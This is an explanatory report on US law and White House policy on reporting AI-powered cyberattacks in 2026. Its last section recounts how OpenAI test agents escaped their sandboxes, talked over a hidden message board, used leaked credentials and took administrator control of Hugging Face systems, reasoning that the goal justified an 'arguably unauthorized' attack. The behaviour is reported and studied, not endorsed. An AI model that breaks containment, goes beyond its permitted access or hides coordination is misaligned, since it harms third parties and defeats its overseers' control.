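# The Trump AI task force and the reporting of AI-powered cyberattacks, November 2026

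## How cyberattacks are reported in the United States, and why victims stay silent

On November 12, 2026, the Super Intelligence Force, a group of federal officials that advises President Donald Trump on artificial intelligence, met at the White House and discussed how to get banks, energy companies and other vital businesses to report AI-powered cyberattacks. Officials also recommended that federal agencies limit liability for 12 months or longer so that AI companies would report their own serious incidents. Both ideas are based on the belief that organizations keep quiet because they fear legal trouble. How true that is depends on what American law already requires of victims and what it protects.

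### The basic terms

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions on computers in many steps, with little or no human direction between steps. An agent told to break into a company's network can scan the machines, read the results, write code to exploit a weakness and try something else if that fails. A cyberattack counts as AI-powered when a model does a substantial part of this work, whether a person directs it or an agent acts unasked. A breakout is an episode in which an agent leaves its test environment, or acts on outside systems, without human authorization. In the best-known case, in the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent got out of its testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI and other AI companies then disclosed further breakouts. According to the Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed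 AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), the disclosures often came weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found the episodes.

Critical infrastructure means the sectors whose failure would seriously harm the country's economy or security, such as banking, energy and emergency services. Federal policy recognizes 16 of them. LexBlog's copy of the list includes dams, chemical plants, hospitals, water systems, financial services and information technology.

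*Definitions* (2024), a section of the U.S. Code, gives two more terms broad meanings. A vulnerability is any feature of hardware, software or procedure that could help someone get past a security control, such as a bug in a program or a help desk that resets passwords for anyone who phones. A threat indicator is the information needed to describe or identify a threat, such as the pattern of probing before an attack, the method of getting in, the vulnerability itself or the harm done. In practice it is often something small, like the address of a malicious website.

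In an incident report, the organization concerned tells a government body about a breach, an attack or an unintended model action. A threat indicator can help the next target while revealing little about the last victim, but an incident report usually names the victim and describes what went wrong, which worries lawyers.

### What a victim risks by speaking

Nobody can count silent victims directly, but from July 2022 the FBI could see whom one gang, Hive, had attacked, because its agents had access to the gang's servers. Hive used ransomware, software that locks up a victim's data until the victim pays. The FBI's director, Christopher Wray, said in January 2023 that only about 20% of Hive's victims had gone to law enforcement. That figure may not apply to other attacks, because it covers one gang and one kind of crime, and a company that plans to pay quietly has a special reason to avoid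 the police.

A company that discloses a breach exposes itself to several kinds of legal action. A federal regulator may investigate whether the company's security met its rules, and fine the company if it did not. State attorneys general enforce consumer-protection law and the breach-notification statutes that every state now has. Customers whose data leaked can sue for negligence. Shareholders can sue if the stock falls and the company had earlier overstated its defenses. The credit bureau Equifax faced all of these after a 2017 breach that exposed the data of about 147 million people. In 2019 it agreed to pay at least $575 million, much of it for a consumer fund, to settle with federal agencies and with states and territories. Its shareholders won a separate $149 million.

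Criminal law, by contrast, gives ordinary victims a reason to report. Being hacked is not a crime, and executives risk prosecution mainly for hiding a breach. In October 2022 a San Francisco jury convicted Joseph Sullivan, Uber's former head of security, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a felony after he kept a 2016 breach from regulators. An AI developer whose own system breaks out and intrudes on others is in a harder position, because reporting the intrusion comes close to confessing to it. The main federal computer-crime statute, written in the 1980s, mainly covers intentional access without authorization, and it is far from clear how it applies to an agent that nobody told to attack.

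Many of victims' reasons for silence have nothing to do with liability, so a promise of legal protection would not remove them. Bad publicity drives customers away. The people who would write the report are busy trying to remove the intruder, who may also hear about an investigation. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*, a security vendor's account of a panel held by Congress's audit office, describes how one incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition of an incident. A victim may also not know that AI was involved, because a server log records the commands but not who or what wrote them.

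### The 2015 sharing law

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in December 2015, after hearing from companies that wanted legal protection before they exchanged data on threats. Lawyers often call it "CISA 2015". The law shares its initials by coincidence with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a federal agency that works with infrastructure operators on cyber defense.

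The law's central section, *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* in the U.S. Code, lets a private company monitor its own systems for cybersecurity purposes "notwithstanding any other provision of law". Companies need this permission because federal wiretap law restricts the interception of communications, and to catch an intruder they have to inspect all the traffic on their networks, including the messages of employees, customers and strangers. With written consent, a company may also monitor someone else's systems, which allows security contractors to work. Because the permission covers only cybersecurity purposes, it doesn't extend to reading staff email to find out who is organizing a union.

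A company may also use defensive measures on its own systems, such as blocking traffic or removing malicious code. It may not hack back. The statutory definition of a defensive measure excludes anything that destroys or substantially harms another party's system, or gives unauthorized access to it, unless that party has consented.

Any organization outside the federal government may exchange threat indicators and defensive measures with other such organizations and with the federal government. Before sharing an indicator, it must remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat, either by reviewing the material or by using software designed to do this. This applies only to information that the organization knows, at the time of sharing, identifies a specific person. For example, a bank sharing a fraudulent email would keep the attacker's address but would normally remove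 the name of the clerk who opened it.

Much of this is automated. *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), a Congressional Research Service report, describes the government's Automated Indicator Sharing program. Each participant signs an agreement and connects a server to its security equipment, and the machines then exchange threat indicators in real time. Most of the indicators come from government agencies, though companies contribute too. Privacy was the main worry when Congress debated the bill, but according to the Service, recent inspector general reviews have not found companies or agencies sharing personal information in violation of the law.

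In exchange for taking part, a company gets four main kinds of protection.

The best known protection is against lawsuits. Under the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability*, a court must promptly dismiss any suit against a private company for monitoring its systems, or for sharing or receiving indicators, as long as the company followed the law. To be protected when it shares indicators with the federal government, the company has to use the channel that the Department of Homeland Security runs, with exceptions for follow-up conversations about an earlier indicator and for communications with its own federal regulator about a threat. Emailing an FBI agent directly is lawful, but on the wording of the statute it appears to fall outside the lawsuit protection. Defensive measures also appear to fall outside it, because the liability section covers only monitoring, sharing and receiving, although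 the Congressional Research Service lists protective actions among the shielded activities.

The second protection concerns antitrust law, which makes companies wary of exchanging information with rivals. Two banks may share indicators of a cyber threat or help each other investigate it without violating that law, but they may not use these exchanges to discuss prices, customer lists or plans for competing.

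Third, indicators that a company gives to the government under the law are exempt from the Freedom of Information Act and state public-records laws, and agencies have no discretion to release them. Sharing them also does not waive the company's trade-secret protection or legal privilege.

The statute also bars federal, state, tribal and local governments from using the indicators to regulate a company's lawful activities, and it explicitly includes enforcement actions. Agencies may still draw on what they learn when they write general cybersecurity rules. Because the ban covers only "lawful" activities, a company whose indicators expose a violation of a security requirement cannot be sure it is protected. Prosecutors may use the indicators to pursue certain crimes, including computer fraud, identity theft, espionage and the theft of trade secrets.

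These protections cover only the act of sharing, so the company still faces the consequences of the breach. A customer whose account details end up for sale online can sue the bank over the leak, even if the bank promptly sent the attacker's addresses to Homeland Security. The law also does not override confidentiality clauses in contracts or excuse a company from any other duty to report. It does not require companies to share anything, and it does not permit federal agencies to demand information or make contracts conditional on sharing it.

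The law also contains nothing specific about AI, as the Congressional Research Service points out. This may not matter much for an attack on a bank, because the definition of an indicator covers a method of defeating a security control whether a person or an AI uses it. The law is less suited to reports from an AI developer. An indicator has to describe a threat or a vulnerability, and a developer's internal account of how it trained a model, what it tested and why nobody noticed the agent leaving includes much more than that. The definition of a cybersecurity threat also excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer product's terms of service, so a user who talks a chatbot into ignoring its rules, and does nothing further, has probably not created a threat that a company could report under this law.

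### Two lapses and a December deadline

Congress wrote the law with a ten-year limit, and its protections ended on September 30, 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*. Lawmakers had not agreed on a replacement when a federal government shutdown began at midnight. They revived the law on November 12, 2025, as part of the bill that reopened the government, but only through January 30, 2026. In *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine advised clients to prepare for another lapse.

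The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lapsed after January 30, 2026. On February 3, Trump signed another extension, through September 30. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* notes that Congress made no substantive changes beyond the new expiry date. The extension applied retroactively from September 30, 2025, according to the lawyers' summary *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. Retroactive protection is welcome, but it would not have reassured a lawyer deciding in October 2025 whether to let a client share information.

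Congress extended the law again at the start of September 2026. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, reported that a short-term spending package would keep it in force until December 11. The law therefore had 29 days left when the task force met.

Few people in Washington oppose the law itself. The White House and industry both wanted a ten-year renewal. In early November, banks, utilities and others asked Congress for protection through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*), and business groups were now citing AI as the reason for haste (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). Renewal stalled in the Senate, where Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the homeland security committee, insisted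 that any long renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*).

The Congressional Research Service warned that a lapse might make companies less willing to share information, and that the market for outside security services "may collapse" without the law's explicit authorizations. Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, wrote that without the law, "the lawyers get a veto over the threat feeds". Computer Weekly judged that the six-week lapse in autumn 2025 had apparently had only a limited effect on actual sharing. That was a weak test, because everyone expected Congress to restore the law and companies had little reason to end their arrangements over a few weeks. A lapse that looked permanent could have a very different effect.

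### The 2022 reporting law

The 2015 law made sharing voluntary for companies. After major attacks such as the one on the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the East Coast, Congress decided that voluntary sharing left the government with too incomplete a picture. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, or CIRCIA, became law on March 15, 2022. On paper, it makes reporting to CISA mandatory.

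The reporting duty falls on "covered entities", which the statute defines as organizations in critical infrastructure sectors that also meet a definition CISA must set by regulation. A covered entity must report a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred. It must report any ransom payment within 24 hours, even if the attack would not otherwise have been serious enough to report. Until the incident is over, it must keep the relevant data and send updates when it learns something substantially new. A law firm, an insurer or a security contractor may file the report, but the victim remains responsible for reporting.

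CISA also decides what counts as serious, within limits set by the U.S. Code. At a minimum, there must be a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system, a serious effect on the safety of operations, a disruption of business, or unauthorized access through a cloud provider or another supplier. Near misses do not count. CISA must also consider how sophisticated or novel the attacker's tactics were, which could bring in AI-powered attacks, although the statute does not mention AI. Victims do not have to report whether an AI model carried out the attack, but they must describe the vulnerabilities that the attacker exploited and the defenses that were in place, information that would be useful to a lawyer suing them.

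Congress saw that problem, and the protections in the U.S. Code's *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government* are in one respect stronger than those of 2015. No one can use a report to CISA as evidence in any court or regulatory proceeding, or obtain it in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each party must hand over documents. The same applies to drafts and notes created only to prepare the report. The report is also exempt from public-records laws, and no one can sue a company merely for filing a required report.

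These protections have limits. The lawsuit shield applies only to litigation based solely on the submission of the report, so a company can still be sued over the breach itself, as under the 2015 law. Server logs, internal emails and anything else the company would have created anyway remain open to discovery. The bar on regulators covers only information they got solely through the company's report to CISA, so they may act on the same facts if they get them from another source. The bar also doesn't apply where a regulator expressly lets companies satisfy its own reporting rules by filing with CISA. That exception is awkward for companies, many of which have asked to file a single report with a single agency.

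None of these duties was in force when the task force met, because the statute ties them to dates in a final rule, which was late. CISA published its proposal in April 2024 but missed its October 2025 deadline for the final version. Many commenters wanted a narrower scope, less work and a closer match with other federal rules. In July 2026, SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) attributed part of the delay to a shutdown at the Department of Homeland Security. In late September, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, as Federal News Network reported in *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). The rule went to the White House for review on October 1.

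The CIRCIA mandate had still not taken effect on November 10, two days before the meeting. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that, for the time being, only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA, while everyone else could do so voluntarily. CISA had just released a more detailed form for voluntary reports, which asked whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider. These categories sort attacks by method and do not include AI.

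The 2015 law would still be useful under compulsory reporting. According to the Congressional Research Service, the law supports continual sharing, in all directions, of information that may prevent an attack. Reports under the 2022 law are occasional, go only from victims to the government, and cover attacks that have already happened.

### A bank finds an intruder

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on a Monday in November 2026, security staff at a mid-sized, publicly traded bank find an intruder in its payment network. The intruder has worked all night, testing one route after another and rewriting its tools after each failure, faster than any human could, so the staff conclude that it is an AI agent. It got in with a contractor's stolen password, through an account that the bank had failed to protect with a second login step. It has copied customer records and slowed payments for several hours.

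The bank's staff found the attack by reading network traffic, and the 2015 law protects them for doing so. What happens next depends on whom the bank tells.

The bank must first notify its federal regulator. Under a rule that the federal bank regulators adopted in 2021, it has 36 hours to do so after it determines that a sufficiently disruptive incident has occurred. If it determines this at once, the deadline is nine on Tuesday evening. State breach laws require it to notify customers and often the attorney general. The deadlines vary by state, and some of the laws have special provisions for banks. A listed company must also inform investors. A rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023 gives it four business days to disclose an incident after it decides that the incident is material, meaning important to investors.

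Reporting to CISA is optional. If the final rule were in force and the bank met its definition of a covered entity, the deadline would be 9 a.m. on Thursday. Even then, the bank might not have to file a separate report, because the 2022 law waives the duty where another federal agency already receives substantially similar information on a similar timetable and has an agreement to share it with CISA.

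| Recipient | Must the bank tell them in November 2026? | What protects the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Its federal bank regulator | Yes, within 36 hours | Little as regards the regulator itself, which may act on the notice |
| Customers and state officials | Usually, if personal data leaked | Nothing in the two federal laws; the notice may prompt lawsuits |
| Investors | Yes, if the incident is material | Nothing in the two federal laws; the disclosure is public |
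| CISA | No | For a voluntary report: exemption from public-records laws, no loss of privilege, limits on use as evidence. For threat indicators: the 2015 law |
| Other banks and industry sharing groups | No | For threat indicators: the 2015 law's shields against lawsuits and antitrust claims |
| The FBI | Generally no | The report is lawful, but the 2015 lawsuit shield may not apply |

The legal protections for a voluntary report to CISA are less certain than the table shows. The 2022 law extends its protections to companies that report voluntarily, and Mascellino mentions a separate federal program that can keep their reports from public disclosure. But the law's bar on regulatory use refers to a "covered" incident, and its shield against lawsuits refers to reports that conform to the final rule. Without a final rule, a cautious lawyer could reasonably doubt that either protection applies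 yet.

The missing login step is the fact that could hurt the bank most, and the protections do surprisingly little to limit that harm. If the bank describes the lapse to CISA, the report itself stays out of court. But the regulator is likely to ask about the lapse anyway after the 36-hour notice, and the 2022 law would not stop it from imposing a penalty based on what it learns from its own inquiry. Customers who sue can demand the login records. The bank is therefore somewhat safer if it volunteers only threat indicators, such as the addresses the agent used and the sequence of steps it tried, which is roughly what the 2015 law encourages. Other banks could use those indicators to block the same agent the same day, but they would not learn from them why the login step was missing.

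The bank might also want to call the developer of the AI model the agent seems to run on, a party with no counterpart in older kinds of attack. The developer may be able to find the account behind the attack and shut it off. The bank has no duty to call, but if it does, the 2015 law covers the indicators it shares, as it would between any two private companies. Separate rules on AI developers determine whether the developer must then report anything to the government.

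## June and July 2026: the order on AI security and the coordination group

The White House first took up AI and cybersecurity because the newest AI models could find software flaws faster than people could repair them. That worry led to Trump's order of June 2, 2026 and the coordination group that followed in July, months before unreported attacks became part of the task force's agenda.

### Mythos and the argument over testing

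Mythos, a model from the AI developer Anthropic, alarmed officials. It was so good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that Anthropic withheld it from the public. Kahn (2026) reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that the company shared it only with the government and a small group of technology companies and financial institutions, whose software much of the internet depends on. Anthropic wanted to give them time to fix their code before attackers had a similar tool.

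That time was short, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was soon almost as capable, according to tests by OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute. The government also had no consistent way of responding. Kahn wrote that it stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos but did not examine OpenAI's wider program for GPT-5.5 as closely.

On his first day back in office, Trump revoked President Biden's AI order, which required developers to submit their safety test results. By early May 2026, his officials were discussing a similar measure. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* described a plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them. Economic advisers feared that new rules would slow the technology, while national security officials worried about a major AI-enabled attack.

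Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, went much further on May 6, saying that future models should come out "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The Food and Drug Administration can keep a drug off the market, so the comparison implied compulsory testing. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media. Bloomberg Government's *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (2026) reported that by May 8 the draft order contained no mandatory tests.

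Officials still disagreed about who should run the voluntary tests. The Commerce Department already had a testing center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and several leading developers had agreed to let it examine their models before release. The intelligence agencies also wanted to run the tests. Their best argument was that the center's staff did not necessarily have access to classified information or the most advanced knowledge of hacking.

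Trump was due to sign the order on May 21 with technology executives present. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the executives were already flying to Washington. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned him that morning, and Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also spoken with him. Sacks feared that voluntary review would become licensing in practice and slow American companies in their race with China. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes a person familiar with the discussions who gave the simpler reason that Trump "just hates regulation".

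The law scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) found the objection weak in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, noting that the draft expressly ruled out licensing. They conceded that a review of up to 90 days would delay any developer that took part, but argued that without an order the government would still get access to models through back channels, on terms it set case by case. Sacks still had a point, since a disclaimer in one executive order does not stop a later president from signing another order.

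Trump signed the AI executive order on June 2. In *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, Lennett (2026) found it nearly identical to the shelved version, except that the 90-day period was shortened to 30 days.

### What the June order provides

The Federal Register published the full order as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of its deadlines and requirements apply to federal agencies, which must strengthen their networks and hire more security staff, and none apply to AI developers.

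The part on testing begins with a classified set of tests that measures what a model can do in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign signals intelligence and protects classified networks, consults other officials and decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The developer may also help choose those partners, who could get the model well before the public does.

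CAISSI does not appear in the order under its old or new name. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the center. The NSA therefore got the decision the intelligence agencies had wanted, while the center kept its separate agreements with developers. Those agreements cover biological and chemical weapons as well as cybersecurity, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), which expected the new assessments to build on the center's work.

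Officials completed the framework for voluntary access around the start of August and decided not to publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that the companies at a White House meeting on August 4 had agreed to the framework. The public did not learn which models the framework covered or who the trusted partners were.

The May draft was supposed to bring AI companies into the government's existing information-sharing programs. The signed order contains a voluntary "clearinghouse" for software vulnerabilities, led by the Treasury and open to AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA must also help agencies, states and small operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The order does not require companies to report attacks. It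 also gives them no new legal protection for what they share, so they still depend on the 2015 information-sharing law.

Critics disagreed about how voluntary the order was. Senator Bernie Sanders said it "does almost nothing to protect Americans", while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote of a "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'". Events that month partly supported Thierer's view. The administration forced Anthropic to take Mythos and another model, Claude Fable 5, offline over security worries and relented only weeks later, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. It forced the models offline using export controls, which the order had neither created nor limited.

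### Gold Eagle

The White House announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on July 14, and the news spread widely the next day. According to the White House (2026), Gold Eagle had already begun taking in and ranking vulnerabilities.

The Treasury houses Gold Eagle, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA. Outsiders wondered why a finance ministry was in charge of software flaws. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had led much of the response to Mythos, and big banks were among the first companies to use the model, but that doesn't mean the department has experience dealing with software flaws.

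Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) identified three kinds of private participant under the order. AI companies, or others using their models, search software for flaws. Software makers write the patches, and operators of critical infrastructure install them. The participants therefore exchange details of flaws, evidence that they are real, advice on which to fix first, and the patches. The White House named no members, although Anthropic had said it would join.

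Much of the work concerns open-source software, whose code anyone may read, change and reuse. Commercial products contain a lot of it, often without a record of which pieces, and many of its maintainers are volunteers. In 2021 a flaw in Log4j, a free tool for recording what a program does, took CISA and private companies months to track down and fix. Cybersecurity Dive reported that by 2026 maintainers were complaining of a flood of AI-generated bug reports, some of them startlingly accurate. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross called these developers "important partners". According to the Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), Cairncross also included developers of open-source AI models, a different group, without saying which ones.

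Gold Eagle is meant to prevent duplicated work in two ways. Participants coordinate their scanning so that they don't all search the same popular program while nobody looks at an obscure one. When reports arrive, software compares them and merges those that describe the same flaw. Katie Moussouris, a longtime specialist in vulnerability disclosure, doubted that coordinating scans would achieve much. She told Cybersecurity Dive that coordination "only works on the people inside the tent" and that researchers elsewhere will keep scanning whatever they like. She thought it more realistic to stop federal agencies from duplicating one another's scans.

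Mayer Brown noted that the announcement did not explain how the program would choose software to test, how long findings would stay among the participants, or whether a software maker could warn customers outside the program. The announcement also did not say what members had to do about the flaws they learned of. The Next Web's *The White House’s Gold Eagle wants to patch cyber flaws* added that the White House had not said which agency ran the system from day to day or how it would protect the data. A central store of unpatched flaws would be very valuable to a hostile government.

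### One flaw, from model to operator

Suppose an AI model used by a company in the program finds a flaw in an open-source library that unpacks compressed files. An attacker could use a specially made file to take over any machine that opens it. Dozens of products contain the library, including the software a small water utility uses to monitor its pumps.

The company sends a report to Gold Eagle. Accounts from July disagreed about where reports entered the system, but *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) summarizes a clearer description that CISA gave on August 14. Gold Eagle checks whether the flaw is real and whether someone has already reported it. If the report meets the usual standards for disclosure, Gold Eagle opens a case in VINCE, an older online platform where people who find flaws can talk in confidence with those who must fix them.

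The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University runs VINCE. The center has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). It judges how urgent the case is and contacts the library's maintainers and the companies known to use the library in their products. A maintainer writes a patch, perhaps with help from the government and industry engineers attached to the program. The maker of the pump software then has to put the patched library into its product, test it and send out an update.

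Only the utility can complete the repair, by installing that update when it can safely interrupt the monitoring. If the equipment is too old to patch, the utility can disconnect it from the internet instead. The flaw is normally made public only after a fix exists, because publishing the patch also shows attackers where the flaw was.

Gold Eagle mostly speeds up the early steps, which may not be the slow ones. The security firm Mandiant said in March that patches arrived, on average, seven days after attackers had a working exploit. Nobody in the program can order a maintainer to write a patch or a utility to install one. An expert quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* said that coordination does not create the engineers or maintenance windows that repairs require. Moussouris also warned that the Carnegie Mellon team had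 too few analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. She still saw value in a clearinghouse that removed false and duplicate reports before they reached volunteers, if the government ran it well.

The company that reported the flaw also has to worry about lawsuits. A senior White House official said that Gold Eagle depended on the 2015 sharing law. For information sent to the government, that law normally protects companies from lawsuits only if they use Homeland Security's channel. K&L Gates warned clients not to assume that a report routed through a university's platform would qualify. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former federal security official, said that companies might withhold information without clearer protection, especially when a flaw had no fix yet.

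### Attacks that nobody ordered

Neither the order nor the published plans for Gold Eagle specifically addressed AI agents that attack without instructions. The order's criminal section directs the attorney general to prioritize cases against "anyone who utilizes AI" to break into computers, and it mentions people "employing AI agents" to take data unlawfully. Both phrases imply a person who wants the break-in, so they fit a developer whose test has gone wrong far less well.

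The NSA's benchmark comes closer to addressing breakouts, because a model that scores highly could do serious damage if it escaped. But a capability test does not show what a model will do unasked. The developer also decides whether and when to submit the model, and a breakout can happen during internal testing, long before any release. The unpublished framework may contain terms on such episodes, but only its participants would know.

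Better defenses and faster patches would help against any intruder, human or not, but the government would not learn from them that an intrusion had taken place. In *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein advised clients to keep reporting active incidents through the existing channels because Gold Eagle handles only vulnerabilities. A developer whose agent broke into another company's systems, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face that summer, could therefore send Gold Eagle the flaw the agent had used without mentioning the break-in.

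## Summer 2026: the OpenAI agent that attacked Hugging Face, and the late disclosures

On the weekend of July 11, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI found out on July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement. Many agents took part, although news reports often describe only one. Most ran on the same unreleased model in separate tests, and they exchanged notes as they worked.

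### The test

OpenAI wanted to know how well its newest models could attack software. It tested them as agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems based on real flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. To solve a problem, an agent must exploit the flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards, because a model that refuses to write attack code would score low however dangerous it was.

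Some of the problems may have had no solution. OpenAI disclosed in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that none of its models had ever solved 198 of them. These made up 93% of the problems that the agents discussed with one another during the attack.

A research prototype carried out most of the attack. It was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that played a smaller part. OpenAI had trained the prototype to be persistent and to work with other agents. Agents that got stuck started looking for answers outside the test and guessed that Hugging Face might host them.

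Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to keep it away from other systems. The agents got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software packages and had its own connection to the internet. They also used this service as a message board.

The break-in did not raise the agents' scores. Most of them already had the flag, which they had worked out from code published online. They kept going because they had read that the test checked whether an agent had exploited the intended vulnerability. OpenAI's own version of the test did not check this.

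### Warnings from May to early July

OpenAI later found that its agents had used Hugging Face accounts without permission about two months before the attack. According to OpenAI's August 26 technical report, an agent needed a missing file on May 13 and reasoned that Hugging Face might have it. The agent searched for the file with a user's access token, a kind of password for programs, that someone had left exposed on the internet. On May 26, other agents found six exposed tokens, used them to create a repository on Hugging Face, and set up a relay there that let them reach other websites. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July attack, and the agents were working on unrelated tasks, but it was still a breakout because nobody had authorized them to use other people's accounts.

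OpenAI's staff noticed some of this activity as it happened. In late May an internal team found some cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

The agents used the package service so heavily that it crashed on July 4. The next day, responders discovered that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They shut it down, rebuilt it and told its maker about one of the flaws. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on July 7, and by July 8 the agents were back on the internet. The company wrote that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Other employees had known about the board for weeks. A law that requires a company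 to report what it knows has to account for the fact that the people who write its reports may learn of a problem after other employees do.

### Inside Hugging Face

On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. The next day, agents uploaded malicious datasets that made Hugging Face's servers reveal secrets and then run the agents' commands. In under 13 hours, the agents went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines.

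The agents ran code on 41 of the site's data-processing workers. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected passwords and keys for databases, cloud accounts and the company's internal messaging platform. They also took private test data and copied some of it into public datasets on the site. One agent changed a private code repository and proposed adding the change to the company's software, but no release included it.

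Some agents noticed that they might be doing something wrong. In reasoning that OpenAI published, one called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and risky, then added, "Yet goal solution."

### Two companies investigate the same intruder

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a system that uses AI to sort real threats from routine security alerts. The company then needed to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own machines, and finished in hours a job that would normally take days.

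By July 16, Hugging Face could say that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole attack, but not which model the agents ran on or who was running them. Few victims would have learned even that much. Hugging Face has AI specialists on its staff, while a rural hospital with the same logs might have attributed the attack to a very active human hacker.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but as a customer worried that the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged odd activity on OpenAI's research network. On July 20, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already canceled two of them, and had found the same storage account and the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Now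 we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, called this his favorite detail of the story.

OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public the next. Its July 21 statement, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), called the attack an "unprecedented cyber incident". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the company strongly believed "there was no malicious intent". The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* said it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement, and that the incident would probably raise questions about liability and disclosure.

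When Hugging Face published a 23-page report in late July, OpenAI added only seven bullet points to its earlier statement. Fortune reported that security researchers and executives were pressing OpenAI hard to release more. OpenAI published its full technical report 36 days after its first announcement.

### The harm, and what OpenAI changed

OpenAI stressed that the attack had not affected its customers' data or its products. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, and no sign that altered software had reached users. Its first notice mentioned "a limited set of internal datasets" and "several credentials". The August report also listed private code and dozens of keys to other companies' services, which made the theft look considerably larger.

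Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* argued that readers should treat the reassurances as limited to what investigators checked. If investigators found no bulk copying in the logs they reviewed, data may still have left the system by a route those logs did not cover. The caution is fair, though nobody has shown that the agents did lasting damage. They were looking for test answers, and a criminal with the same access could have done much worse.

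OpenAI blocked the ExploitGym test on July 20 and stopped all work with the research model on July 25. It later cut off live internet access during training and evaluation. It also expanded automated monitoring of its models' written reasoning, aiming to alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying behavior. Staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. A new response plan will specify who decides whether to notify outside parties.

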